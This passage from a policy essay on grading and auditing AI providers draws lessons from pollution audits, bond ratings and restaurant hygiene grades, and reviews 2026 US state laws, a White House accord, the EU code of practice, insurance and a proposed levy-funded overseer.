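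The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The parallel with AI is also imperfect, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney but no instrument measures how well a company manages catastrophic risks. Repeat checks would still work for parts of an AI audit, such as jailbreak tests and counts of releases that broke the company's own rules. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the worst polluters, which gave the plants reason to care about an honest report.

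Bond ratings are another warning about charging the companies being rated. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that were of lower quality or from which it could expect high fees, where an agency would have the most to gain from generous ratings.

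Decades later, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The payment system was only part of the cause, since the agencies also had poor models and the housing market collapsed. Bond raters find out which borrowers default, but an AI rater may go years without a disaster that exposes an overly generous grade, so a bias could last longer.

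Ratings can become too generous even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of spotting that a provider is careless. A careless provider with one auditor passes 20% of the time. If it can quietly ask three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best report, its chance of passing rises to

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Assigning auditors to providers at random would prevent this, and so would a public record of every audit that a provider starts. A rule that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result does not prevent it.

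### What public grades achieved in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene in 1998, with the grade shown on a card in the window. An A required at least 90 points out of 100. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

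Later work did not support the health result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and noticed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness also fell afterwards in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The grades seem to have changed where people ate and what inspectors recorded, but it is much less clear that they made anyone healthier.

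This is a reason to test whether a grading scheme for AI providers reduces incidents, not just whether scores improve. Publicity may also work less well for AI. A diner who ignores a C grade risks getting sick himself, while most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would never have chosen the provider. A public grade can help with privacy or reliability, which customers have their own reasons to care about. For dangerous capabilities, someone has to attach a penalty to a poor grade.

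### An overseer for the auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several grades, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm good at testing for biological weapons knowledge wouldn't automatically qualify to inspect data security.

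The proposal has detailed rules on auditor independence. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and a public register would list conflicts of interest. Auditors would also disclose their contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient firm. Unlike under today's voluntary arrangements, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason.

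Accountants' rule against depending too much on one client would be hard to copy for AI audits. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. A firm with only frontier AI clients, all paying the same, would need ten of them to stay within a 10% limit and seven to stay within 15%, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that audit firms could also take other kinds of work.

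An overseer also doesn't remove the basic conflict of interest. Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB checks the audits afterwards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they call for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. None of the American laws and agreements adopted that year separates the auditor's pay from the company.

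They also propose a public tracker that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions, and would be updated as soon as something important changed. Of the institutional proposals, this comes closest to a continuously updated public rating, though it would report conclusions and leave others to assign tiers.

### What the laws and agreements require

| Text | Who examines the provider | Is it compulsory? | What must the public see? | Public grade? |
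|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Verifiers that the state designates | No | The criteria for verifiers | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Registration is, from 2029; the law itself requires no audits | Information about the auditors | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the provider hires | Yes, every year from 2028, for large providers | A summary and a redacted report | No, but the auditor states whether the provider substantially complied |
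| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that works with the provider | No | Nothing specified | No |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office, with some outside evaluators | No, but it is a way to meet legal duties | The list of signatories | No, only signed or not signed |

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write rules by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also decide what would justify suspending one, such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any company to use a verifier.

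An earlier version of the bill came much closer to creating tiers. A California State Assembly analysis describes two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and an "advanced safety" standard for substantially exceeding them. The enacted law omits this distinction, so buyers will be able to learn that a verifier is qualified but not that a provider has met the higher standard.

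From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law to register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not send someone who had a relevant job at the audited company within the past 12 months. The rule on auditors moving to the audited company is weaker. An earlier draft banned them from joining it for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job soon after.

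The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond. The state estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

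Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of these texts that requires providers to undergo independent audits. It applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, which helped IBM reach the top of the transparency index, used less than 1% of that many operations in its final training run.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the provider and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted material and must describe its methods, its conflicts of interest and any important departures from the law. A named lead auditor signs the report. The provider must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets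 and security details.

State officials get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. This gap is odd, because the officials who most need the full text are those who suspect a provider of redacting a serious failing.

The audit covers catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, not the protection of ordinary customers' files. It mostly checks whether the provider follows its own safety framework, however lax that is. A rater could therefore score the framework first, as SaferAI does, and then subtract points for any promise the auditor finds the provider has broken.

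Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A thorough AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so the fine alone is a weak reason to buy one. The law doesn't say how deep an audit must go, so a provider could choose a much cheaper one.

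Other governments may go further. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the US government would license the organisations that audit large AI developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of the same idea.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The outside auditor reports to the company's board committee.

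Signing the accord does very little to distinguish one signatory from another. The July AI Safety Index graded five signatories, from C+ to F. The accord could still be useful if a buyer asked each signatory for its auditor's name and report, and put those that refused in a lower tier.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Providers that don't sign must show this another way and may face more questions from regulators. Initially, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

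This makes three rough tiers, which match the AI Safety Index badly. Mistral is in the top tier but came last in the index, while Meta is in the bottom tier but came fourth. Signing is a promise about future conduct, and a company may refuse for legal reasons while doing most of what the code requires. A rater should therefore give some credit for a signature but more for evidence that the provider has kept to the code. The underlying law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

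The US government also has a rating process of a kind, a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. An executive order set it up on 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind the review and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Buyers can't use a rating if nobody outside the process has seen its criteria.

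### Insurers and large buyers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a provider's risk, so it has more reason than most raters to be accurate. Insurers could require an audit before selling a policy and charge careful providers less. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit insurance for those risks.

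Insurance gives much weaker incentives for disasters, because policies have limits. Suppose better safeguards would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. They would save the public $10 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save only

0.001 × $50 million = $50,000,

so it would have no reason to offer a discount larger than that. It also has little data from which to set a price. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate losses, such as leaked files and faulty code, far better than rare catastrophes.

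Large buyers can require audits before they buy, without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A national government buying for all its departments could probably impose such terms on OpenAI, though a single town hall couldn't.

If buyers paid for the audit, the auditor would no longer depend on the seller. Forty ministries could share a $1 million audit for $25,000 each, but each would prefer to let the other 39 pay and then read the result. Investors had the same temptation when they paid for bond ratings, because the ratings were easy to copy and pass on. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem by requiring every ministry to pay its share.

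### A central fund with separate jobs

The evidence from Gujarat and the bond market supports paying auditors from a fund that providers contribute to but don't control. An overseer would accredit auditors and pay them a fixed fee. It would assign each provider an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. For some providers, a second team would repeat part of the audit. The overseer would publish what the auditors confirmed and at what level of assurance, and buyers would choose their own cut-offs for each use.

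The cost is modest by the industry's standards. AAL-2 audits of nine providers would cost about $9 million a year at the lower estimate, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $1.8 million. If the overseer cost as much as the early estimate for California's register, the total would be $15.8 million to $20.8 million, or roughly $2 million per provider.

Random assignment would be awkward at first because few firms can do this work, and an auditor that already knows a provider's systems may find problems faster than a newcomer. The overseer could keep the same auditor for two or three years before drawing another. Providers would worry about unfamiliar auditors seeing their secrets, so they would need a right to object to a particular auditor, and the overseer would decide whether the objection is reasonable.

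Indices published by non-profits would still be useful, partly because non-profits can criticise the overseer. They can also grade things an official body may avoid, such as a company's lobbying.

### How a rating scheme could go wrong

Once a grade affects sales, providers will concentrate on whatever it measures, and raters can unintentionally help them. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them. To limit gaming, a rater can combine a stable core of public indicators with private tests that change each year. Brundage and colleagues would forbid providers to train on an auditor's test questions. They would also plant distinctive data among the questions so that auditors might later detect whether a model had trained on them.

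**Audit requirements can entrench large firms.** A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a provider with $500 million and 10% for one with $10 million. Large providers can also send more people to the meetings where standards are developed. California's law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which brings expertise but also lets those companies influence the rules. Exempting small providers, as Illinois does, saves them the expense but leaves them with no audit to show customers. A levy in proportion to revenue would be better, because it could pay for a narrow audit of any small provider that wants one. Accepting an audit done for a similar requirement where practicable, as SB 813 does, is also sensible.

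**Political use.** A government that controls the grades can use them against a company it dislikes or to protect a national champion. Published reasons, a right of appeal and a rater that takes no part in negotiations make this harder. The overseer's money should come from the levy rather than a yearly vote, so that politicians can't cut its budget after an unwelcome report. Its directors could serve fixed terms that don't all end under the same government. These protections would not stop a government determined to exclude a provider, but they would force it to contradict the published rating openly.

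People may read a top tier as a guarantee, just as they relax when they see an AAA credit rating or an A in a restaurant window. After the White House accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended, although the companies had only promised audits at that point (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

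A law can also give certification too much weight. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued. In the enacted version, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This seems the right balance, since a careful provider gets some credit in court and an injured person can still win.

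The label should be narrow. "Suitable for confidential documents until June 2027, on the basis of an AAL-2 audit" is much harder to mistake for a general promise of safety than "top tier". The rater should also publish how many top-tier providers later had serious incidents. Over time, that record would give buyers the failure rates they need to set their cut-offs.
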